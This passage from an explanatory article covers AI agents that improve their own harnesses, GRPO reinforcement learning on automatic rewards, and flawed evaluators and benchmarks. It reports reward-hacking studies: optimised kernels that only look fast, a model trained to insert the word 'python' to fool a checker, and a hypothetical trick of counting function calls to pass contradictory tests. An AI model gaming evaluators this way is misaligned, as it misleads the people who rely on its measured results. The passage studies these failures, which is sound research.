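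The main run lasted eight days without human help. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

#### What changed in the agent

The original agent always built on its best program and put the full history of its work into most prompts. The final agent sorts its attempts under five broad strategies, such as a cautious one and an aggressive rewrite, and divides its effort among them. Every five steps, it tries to improve the best program so far under a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were between 7 and about 50 times shorter than the original agent's, which left money for more attempts.

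Some changes did less than they appear to. A rule meant to avoid choosing a program that had scored well by luck never changed which program was chosen. Another edit fixed a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop fixed this flaw when it could have exploited it. But the fix may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher.

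#### Results on other benchmarks

The final grade is probably somewhat too high, because the outer loop used that same grade to pick the best of a hundred agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, all of which give better agents higher scores.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
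|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three. Its lead over the human-built agent was clear on ALE-Bench but within the noise on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because nothing in the search resembled weather forecasting, but it rests on three runs of one task. The changes after step 47 made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench.

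The final harness also helped stronger models on ALE-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash, given a larger budget, scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, the final harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's score.

Reward hacking also fell. Agents optimised the speed of small graphics-chip programs in isolation, and the researchers then used each program in training a real model. They counted a hack if the program was faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speed-up or crashed in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so hacks fell from 21 to 12, and the final agent had three fewer than the human-built one. The definition also covers honest optimisation that doesn't carry over to real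 use. The final agent's prompts remind the model that a private test will score its work, which may explain part of the fall, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which change was responsible.

Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The agents in the external tests all came from the run that accepted seven, so those results may show how the method performs when a run goes well.

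#### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The paper calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted agent becomes the code that the next round edits. But the human-built agent made all the edits in the main run, so its results could not show whether an improved agent is better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for three of each to establish that this difference was real. The researchers call the result inconclusive, and more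 runs would have cost too much. The similar final grades do show that an agent produced by the loop can run it about as well as one built by people.

### More reliable success or new abilities

A higher success rate can mean that the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, which Kim and colleagues call *elicitation*, or that it solves tasks it never solved before, which they call *expansion*. They optimised harnesses with Meta-Harness, then ran each agent 64 or 128 times per task to tell the two apart.

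On LawBench, the test of predicting legal charges, an optimised harness put a small model ahead of a larger one, but only with few attempts per task. The new harness raised the small model's pass@1 from 18.9% to 44.0%. Given 64 attempts per task, the small model solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once with the old harness and 56 with the new one, losing four and gaining seven. The 49 tasks it solved with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained in pass@1.

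Those points help anyone who gets one attempt per task, but they add little for a loop that can make many attempts and pick out the successes. Researchers debate the same distinction in models trained on automatic rewards.

Coverage did grow in some cases:

- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several articles. For one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the old harness repeated the question as its second search and missed the right article in all 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name that it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.
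- In AppWorld, agents operate simulated phone and computer apps. Two optimised harnesses raised the share of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts from 82.5% to 88.9% and 92.1%. The better of them equalled the same model in its old harness with more reasoning per step.
- On USPTO, which asks for the ingredients of a chemical reaction, the number of tasks solved at least once went from 28 to 32 out of 100.

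Kim and colleagues suggest that a harness has more room to expand coverage when the agent can act on its surroundings, because a better search or action brings in information the model didn't have. When the input is fixed, as on LawBench, the harness can mostly just rearrange it. USPTO fits this explanation less well, though its gain was small.

Gains were limited on hard tasks, even when the agent could search. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the small model solved 70.7% at least once with its old harness and 73.2% with the better of two new ones. A model four times larger solved 78.0% with the old harness. The researchers then repeated the optimisation using more hard questions. The share solved on a single attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once stayed at 73.2%.

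An optimised harness can also lower performance on new tasks. Kim and colleagues moved the text-sorting harness to three new datasets, and its pass@64 fell below the original harness's on all of them, by 6 to 11 points. One reason was that the harness chose its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels, and one of its prompts allowed several labels per answer. That prompt suited LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but the harness also used it for a dataset of bank customers' questions that each have exactly one correct label. When a customer needed a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the harness gave the question two labels, and the answer was marked wrong even though one of them was correct.

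## Training the model on automatic rewards

A loop can also use the evaluator's scores to train the model itself. The model learns to imitate its high-scoring attempts and, in most current methods, to avoid its low-scoring ones.

### Fine-tuning on attempts that passed

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next token, then samples one. Training on a text adjusts the weights slightly so that each token in the text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The text can be an expert's solution, which the model learns to imitate, or one of the model's own successful attempts, which it becomes more likely to repeat.

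A test suite can therefore produce training material without any human solutions:

1. Run the agent several times on each of many tasks.
2. Test the results, and discard the trajectories that failed.
3. Train the model on the remaining trajectories, skipping any text that came from tools.
4. Repeat with the new model.

STaR, a 2022 method, used automatic rewards to train a model on reasoning problems. An agent can also serve as the evaluator in place of a test suite. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an agent inspect and grade software that no ready-made tests could cover. Training data chosen using these grades worked better than randomly chosen data.

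This kind of fine-tuning ignores failures, which may be most of the data. It also gets most of its examples from the tasks on which the agent least needs training. With ten attempts per task, a task the agent solves 90% of the time supplies about nine trajectories, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies about one.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* learns from failures as well. The best-known method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares several attempts at the same task:

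1. The model makes G attempts at a task, say eight.
2. The evaluator gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

4. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage.
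5. The changed model makes new attempts at other tasks.

If π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to attempt yᵢ, step 4 moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) × the sum over attempts of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of yᵢ. Fine-tuning on passed attempts follows the same formula with 1 in place of Aᵢ for a pass and 0 for a fail.

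Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each pass if seven had passed, so a rare success on a hard task counts for much more than a routine one.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens less than 1% of the time on a task the model solves in half of its attempts, but 92% of the time on a task it solves in one of a hundred. Some versions of GRPO discard such groups.

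Now suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts one of the six failures. With three passes, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each pass has an advantage of +1.29 and each remaining failure has −0.77. The wrongly accepted attempt gets +1.29 instead of −0.58, so a third of the total positive advantage goes to an incorrect attempt.

A false pass does more harm on a task the model can't yet solve. If all eight attempts are wrong, the model learns nothing from an accurate evaluator, but a single false pass gets +2.65 and is the only attempt reinforced. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors in training, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator instead rejects one of the two correct attempts in the original example, that attempt gets −0.38 and the model becomes less likely to repeat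 it.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, publicly demonstrated that this kind of training works on a large scale. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a version called R1-Zero directly from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. The training included no worked examples of how to reason, yet R1-Zero's written reasoning grew longer as training went on.

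*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero did very well on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. Checking the final answer does little to make the text readable. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on some example solutions before the reinforcement learning. The R1-Zero approach worked poorly on a smaller model with 32 billion weights, while *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, worked well.

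### Training coding agents

Developers now train coding agents in much the same way, but each attempt takes far more resources. The agent needs a working copy of a software project with everything installed, and it may take a hundred steps or more to read the code, edit it and run tests. The Qwen Team therefore built hundreds of thousands of executable tasks from GitHub. The test suite checks only the final state of the project and returns a single pass or fail. The team also filters out badly specified tasks and monitors how the agents pass the tests.

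When a long trajectory gets a single reward, it is hard to tell which steps deserved it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the bug at step 10 but breaks something else at step 90, training makes all its steps less likely, including the one that found the bug. Training also makes wasted steps more likely if the agent takes forty of them and then succeeds.

Averaging over many attempts eventually shows which actions help, but slowly. Suppose half of an agent's attempts begin by reading the error log. Those attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the others succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 25%, so attempts that read the log have an average advantage of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +0.12. But a single attempt gets +1.73 if it succeeds and −0.58 if it fails. The agent would need about 300 attempts that read the log before their average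 advantage was twice its standard error, and a long trajectory contains many such choices.

Scoring individual steps would help if the scores were reliable. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic problems for which they knew every correct intermediate step. Adding checks on those steps to the reward improved accuracy and reduced reward hacking. In real software tasks, the correct steps aren't known in advance, so a model would have to score them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model against such a scorer. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, so much of what the model had learned was a style that scored well.

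### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or, like many harness changes, mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

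Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a model solves task A 20% of the time and task B 1% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to about 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. Performance on task B can easily decline because, with eight attempts per group, about 92% of its groups initially contain no success and provide no learning signal, while updates from other tasks keep changing the weights.

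Yue and colleagues concluded that current training helps models find answers more efficiently but adds no new reasoning. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation, by contrast, raised success rates at every number of attempts.

#### Lucky answers

Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore counted a success only if a judge model also found the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva and little on two easier sets.

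Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the error-log example. Correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average if it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, even though the evaluator checks only the answer. But the evaluator also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

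Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that the models rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues' result depends on a judge model with only 8 billion weights, though the model graded each solution several times and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

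#### Tasks just out of reach

In 2025 nobody outside the companies knew what most models had been trained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own from scratch. They used tiny models, with 100 million weights, and problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. GRPO then improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, provided the GRPO training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts.

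Agents that use tools may have more room to improve, because one step can obtain information that the next step needs. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent with GRPO on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the agent had to search once to learn what to search for next, it could solve 77 before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training made no difference, so this is weak evidence of new abilities. The evidence that GRPO did better than imitation is stronger. An agent fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 of the 100. The GRPO agent solved nine that the imitation agent could not, and failed on only one that the imitation agent solved.

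The clearest experiment is also the simplest. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of both. Before using GRPO, Qu gave some models a few worked examples of such sequences. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Worked examples of sequences | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@64 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO | pass@64 after GRPO |
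|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Without examples, the model performed each operation perfectly but never produced a correct sequence, so GRPO had nothing to reward. With 100 examples, it sometimes succeeded, and GRPO then raised both measures sharply. With 300, it already solved most problems, and GRPO mainly made it more reliable. A different model, Gemma-3-1B, also scored zero on the test problems without examples, yet GRPO raised its pass@1 to 48%. It had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to its logs, and those few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to work.

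These findings are compatible. GRPO can reinforce only what the model happens to do, so its effect depends on how often the model already succeeds. It mostly makes the model more reliable on familiar tasks, can expand its abilities on tasks it rarely solves, and does nothing on tasks it never solves. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so they don't show what the much larger training runs at leading companies can achieve.

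### Noisy rewards

A model can learn from a surprisingly inaccurate evaluator if the errors are random. Let a be the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, as before. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so learning depends on J, the rate at which the evaluator passes correct attempts minus the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. An evaluator that passes 10% of incorrect attempts and fails 5% of correct ones has a J of 0.85, which should slow training only a little. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about correctness, and below zero they train the model to produce incorrect attempts.

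Experiments roughly match the formula. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But the formula doesn't guarantee that training will work. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4. False passes also harm training more than false fails at the same J.

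Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one surveyed experiment, an arithmetic checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model didn't adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it didn't earn enough reward. An evaluator's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on.

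### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when a coin toss decided each reward, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards should not improve a model, since they give every attempt an expected advantage of zero. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

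In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, say 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. For such tokens, clipping therefore blocks some decreases but no increases, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

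This model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. At those rates, an increase from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 percentage points of accuracy, so more frequent code alone can't explain a gain of 21 points.

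Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it makes fewer mistakes for them to reinforce. It holds that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the results.

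Memory of the test can't fully explain the gains, since Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one after a little more training on selected material. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. On responses written by the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs but gained only 4.5 points on average, so picking the best run exaggerates the effect of random rewards. The averages still show that the starting model affects the outcome even when the training data and rewards are the same.

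A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend also training the same model on random rewards as a baseline. They recommend testing more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen. They also recommend using questions written after the model's training data ended. On AIME 2025, which meets that condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly outperformed random ones.

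The untrained model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a good prompt, such as one with a few worked examples. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored badly before training partly because the test put each question in a chat format that the model wasn't used to. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one.

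## Why the objective must be precise and consistent

Revision, search and training all push an agent towards whatever the evaluator rewards. None of them includes a step for clarifying unclear instructions, so a flaw in the objective can misdirect every round.

### What the two words mean

An objective is *precise* if competent readers would grade the same work alike. "Handle dates sensibly" is imprecise because one reader might accept 1 January 1850 as a customer's date and another might reject it. "Reject any year before 1900" is precise because both would reject that date. In the study by Peng and colleagues, annotators agreed with the final labels well enough to suggest that single rubric items can come close to this standard.

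An objective is *consistent* if it meets four conditions:

- Some piece of work can satisfy all of it.
- Its rankings contain no cycles, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- It doesn't drift, so the same work would get the same grade in round 1 and round 50.
- The instructions and the evaluator ask for the same thing.

An objective can be precise and consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rule that treats every "03/04/2026" as 4 March gets the date wrong for British customers, who write the day first.

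The effect of an imprecise objective depends on how consistently the grader interprets it. Suppose the objective says that a date parser should handle dates "sensibly", and a judge model interprets that word strictly in half of its calls. A parser that accepts 1850 then fails in about half of the rounds. The agent adds a limit on the year, and in some later round the judge marks the parser down for rejecting a valid date. If the judge interprets the word the same way every time, the loop settles on that interpretation. The programmer may have meant something else, and can't tell from the scores that the interpretations differ.

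### Requirements that contradict each other

Suppose two programmers write tests for a date parser. One expects "03/04/2026" to give 3 April and the other expects 4 March. A revision loop changes the parser to pass the first test, which makes it fail the second, and then does the reverse. No parser can pass both tests without detecting which one is running, so the loop alternates until the budget runs out.

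Hill climbing gets stuck when tests contradict each other. If two of six tests require different date orders, a program that doesn't game the tests can pass at most five. Switching the date order only swaps one failure for the other, so the score doesn't improve and the loop keeps whichever order it tried first.

When tests are contradictory, every honest attempt fails. If one attempt in a GRPO group passes by a trick, training reinforces only that trick. For example, the code might count calls to the function and return April on the first call and March on the second.

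The surest way to show that an objective doesn't contradict itself is to produce one piece of work that passes all of its checks. The original programs in MirrorCode and the developers' fixes in the Qwen Team's pipeline are examples of such work.

### Judges whose preferences run in circles

Some loops show a judge model the current candidate and a new one, and keep whichever it prefers. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A loop that starts with B will replace it with A, then A with C, then C with B. After three replacements, each judged an improvement, the loop is back where it started, and it can repeat this cycle forever. In practice, the agent rarely writes the same text twice, which makes the cycle harder to notice.

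A cycle doesn't require any random error. Suppose the judge prefers whichever report is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Report | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Report A beats report B on accuracy and clarity, B beats report C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so they don't rank the reports.

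*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences are inconsistent when it compares three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. The second figure matters more for a feedback loop, since late candidates tend to be close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality. The inconsistency arose partly because judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt.

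Later judges had this problem too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when judging long answers, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

A low rate of inconsistent judgments can also mislead. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rare fault has many chances to appear, and it has many more in a search that keeps dozens of candidates.

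A majority vote over repeated calls would remove cycles that are only noise around one true ranking, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that it won't remove every cycle. The paper found that, in every model and dataset it tested, a single ranking with independent noise could not explain the inconsistencies. Its data include choices in moral dilemmas, so it bears only indirectly on judges that grade work.

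Scoring each candidate separately prevents cycles, because numbers always have an order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) confirms this for methods that use a judge's average or most common score. But Landesberg found that separate scores often tie and give a loop less information than direct comparisons do.

Xu and colleagues combine the two. Their judge compares every candidate with every other, and a statistical model then gives each candidate i a strength βᵢ that best fits the results:

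P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The strengths are numbers, so they can't form a cycle. For 20 chatbots, this approach raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding a newcomer to a list of 20 takes 19 comparisons in the full tournament, but only about five if the opponents are chosen near the newcomer's apparent level.

### Moving standards and wrong labels

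An objective can drift when a provider updates the judge model, somebody tightens the rubric halfway through, or each round uses different test tasks. If the current best candidate scored 0.80 under the old rubric and a better one scores 0.78 under a stricter new rubric, hill climbing will reject the better one. If the new rubric is more lenient, the loop will accept changes that achieve nothing. Karpathy's fixed evaluation file avoids this. When an evaluator has to change, the loop should rescore its current best candidate before comparing anything with it.

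A wrong reference label makes the evaluator conflict with the instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote the prompts of agents that review commercial contracts. Human reviewers had decided which clauses broke the company's rules, and a program turned their feedback into labels. The program labelled a clause acceptable if its record lacked a certain string, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

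One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it acceptable. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then tried to correct this supposed error by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which made the agent match the labels more closely but do its job worse.

This label would have made one number slightly wrong in a one-off evaluation, but it led the loop to remove a rule that applied to every later contract. Small test sets make this more likely. Wahi's compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, so a single label could change a suite's score by more than five percentage points. The other failures he describes concern how optimisers exploit a score, and belong in the discussion of safeguards against that.

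### Several aims in one score

Most goals have more than one part. Suppose program A has 0.90 accuracy and a 0.10-second delay, while program B has 0.88 accuracy and a 0.05-second delay. The goal "Make it accurate and fast" is imprecise because it doesn't determine which program is better.

A *weighted sum* does:

score = accuracy − w × delay

A scores 0.90 − 0.10w and B scores 0.88 − 0.05w, where w is the weight on time in seconds. They are equal when 0.05w = 0.02, or w = 0.4. A scores higher if w is below that, and B scores higher if it is above. Few people have a view about w itself, but they can probably say whether they would give up two points of accuracy to save 0.05 seconds, and their answer shows whether their w is above or below 0.4.

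*Hard limits* replace the weight with a threshold. "The most accurate program with a delay of at most 0.08 seconds" selects B, and a limit of 0.12 seconds selects A. Limits are easy to state and check. But a program that takes 0.081 seconds fails no matter how accurate it is, and reducing the delay further below the limit earns no credit.

A *Pareto frontier* keeps every candidate unless another is at least as good on all measures and better on at least one, so it needs neither a weight nor a threshold. A and B both stay, but a program with an accuracy of 0.87 and a delay of 0.07 seconds is dropped because B is better on both measures. When more than one candidate remains, somebody still has to choose between them.

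The methods can select different programs even when everyone accepts the measurements. For example, a program C with an accuracy of 0.888 and a delay of 0.08 seconds would belong on the frontier, since it is faster than A and more accurate than B. A delay limit of 0.09 seconds would select C, but no weight would, because C beats A only if w is above 0.6 and beats B only if w is below about 0.27.

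#### Results from MoMHa

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, searched for harnesses that are accurate, safe and cheap to run. Safety here meant refusing requests that would harm a particular user while still helping with harmless ones. Their main method ranks harnesses by a weighted sum:

R = accuracy + safety − λ × tokens

The chosen value of λ makes using 1,000 more tokens lower the objective as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. The coding agent that edits the harness also sees the three measures separately, so it can identify which one an edit changed.

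The alternative was a staged search that first maximised accuracy and safety, then cut tokens while letting accuracy fall by at most two points. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the weighted-sum search reached an overall score of 0.611, against 0.584 for the staged search, and produced harnesses that used 95 fewer tokens per task. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this to the first stage settling on a token-heavy design that the second can only trim. When checking factual claims, the staged search kept two model calls per claim and used 1,483 tokens, while the weighted-sum search found a design that usually needs one call and used 536. That design was less accurate, though, at 45.7% against 49.5%.

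This comparison is better evidence about stages than about token limits, because MoMHa didn't test a search that applies a token limit from the first round.

The paper also reports *hypervolume*, which is how much of the space of possible results a method's harnesses match or beat when all three measures are scaled from 0 to 1. The joint search scored 0.481, the staged search 0.425 and a search for accuracy alone 0.362. Comparing methods by hypervolume doesn't require choosing a weight, but the result still depends on how each measure is scaled.

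The weight on tokens lowered accuracy at finding the names of people, places and the like in text, from 69.1% without the token term to 56.2% with it. Mukherjee and Tanjim call this a deliberate trade-off. But if 1,000 tokens count as much as one point of accuracy, losing 12.9 points is justified only if it saves at least 12,900 tokens per task, and their harnesses used about 600 on average. An appendix gives a different weight when describing the code, ten times as large, under which saving 1,290 tokens would be enough. The accuracy figures are averages over 12 models, while the search used only one of them, so the loss during the search may have been smaller. Even so, the paper doesn't make clear which weight the search used, and the two would justify quite different harnesses.

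How the measures were combined mattered less for the paper's main comparison. Among 14 methods, the joint search came first on the paper's own tasks under all eight scoring rules tried. On public benchmarks, it came first under three rules, second under four and third under one. Checking several plausible weights like this takes little effort, and if the winner changes, somebody needs to decide what the trade-off should be.

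### When the tests don't match the instructions

Software tasks taken from GitHub are especially likely to have instructions and tests that don't match, because developers write bug reports for colleagues who know the project and write tests for one particular fix. *The Verification Horizon* divides the problem into *instruction clarity*, which is whether the instructions contain enough information about the intended task, and *instruction-test alignment*, which is whether the tests check what the instructions describe. The Qwen Team found instructions that were only a few words long or pointed to a private Slack discussion. Some tests checked unrelated features, and others required a spelling mistake in the output.

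The team built an agent to find such tasks. It opens the project, runs commands, reads the tests and answers both questions. The final verdict is the majority result of several runs. The team compared the agent's answers with human labels, using *precision* (the share of agent-approved tasks that people also approved) and *recall* (the share of human-approved tasks that the agent also approved).

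The best version of the agent overall judged clarity with 97% precision and 92% recall. Alignment was harder to judge because the agent has to work out what the tests check. The best version for alignment, which had also seen some examples and the developers' own fix, reached 76% precision and 87% recall. These percentages are consistent with the agent approving 41 of 47 aligned tasks, along with 13 it should have rejected. A filter of this quality removes many bad tasks, but about a quarter of the tasks it approves may still be misaligned.

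The Qwen Team then sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Badly specified tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved, which were mostly sound. A task that an agent never solves may therefore be impossible rather than hard. This complicates the advice to train on tasks just out of reach, because a search for difficult tasks will also collect broken ones.

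Training on the filtered tasks gave better results than training without the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. The paper shows this as training curves for one model and doesn't report whether repeated runs would give similar results. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is also hard to interpret because OpenAI later found that many of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

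#### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude tasks with such problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

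They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. One task asked for a code-checking tool to show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked extra features. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The instructions described one bug and the tests checked all three.
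- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

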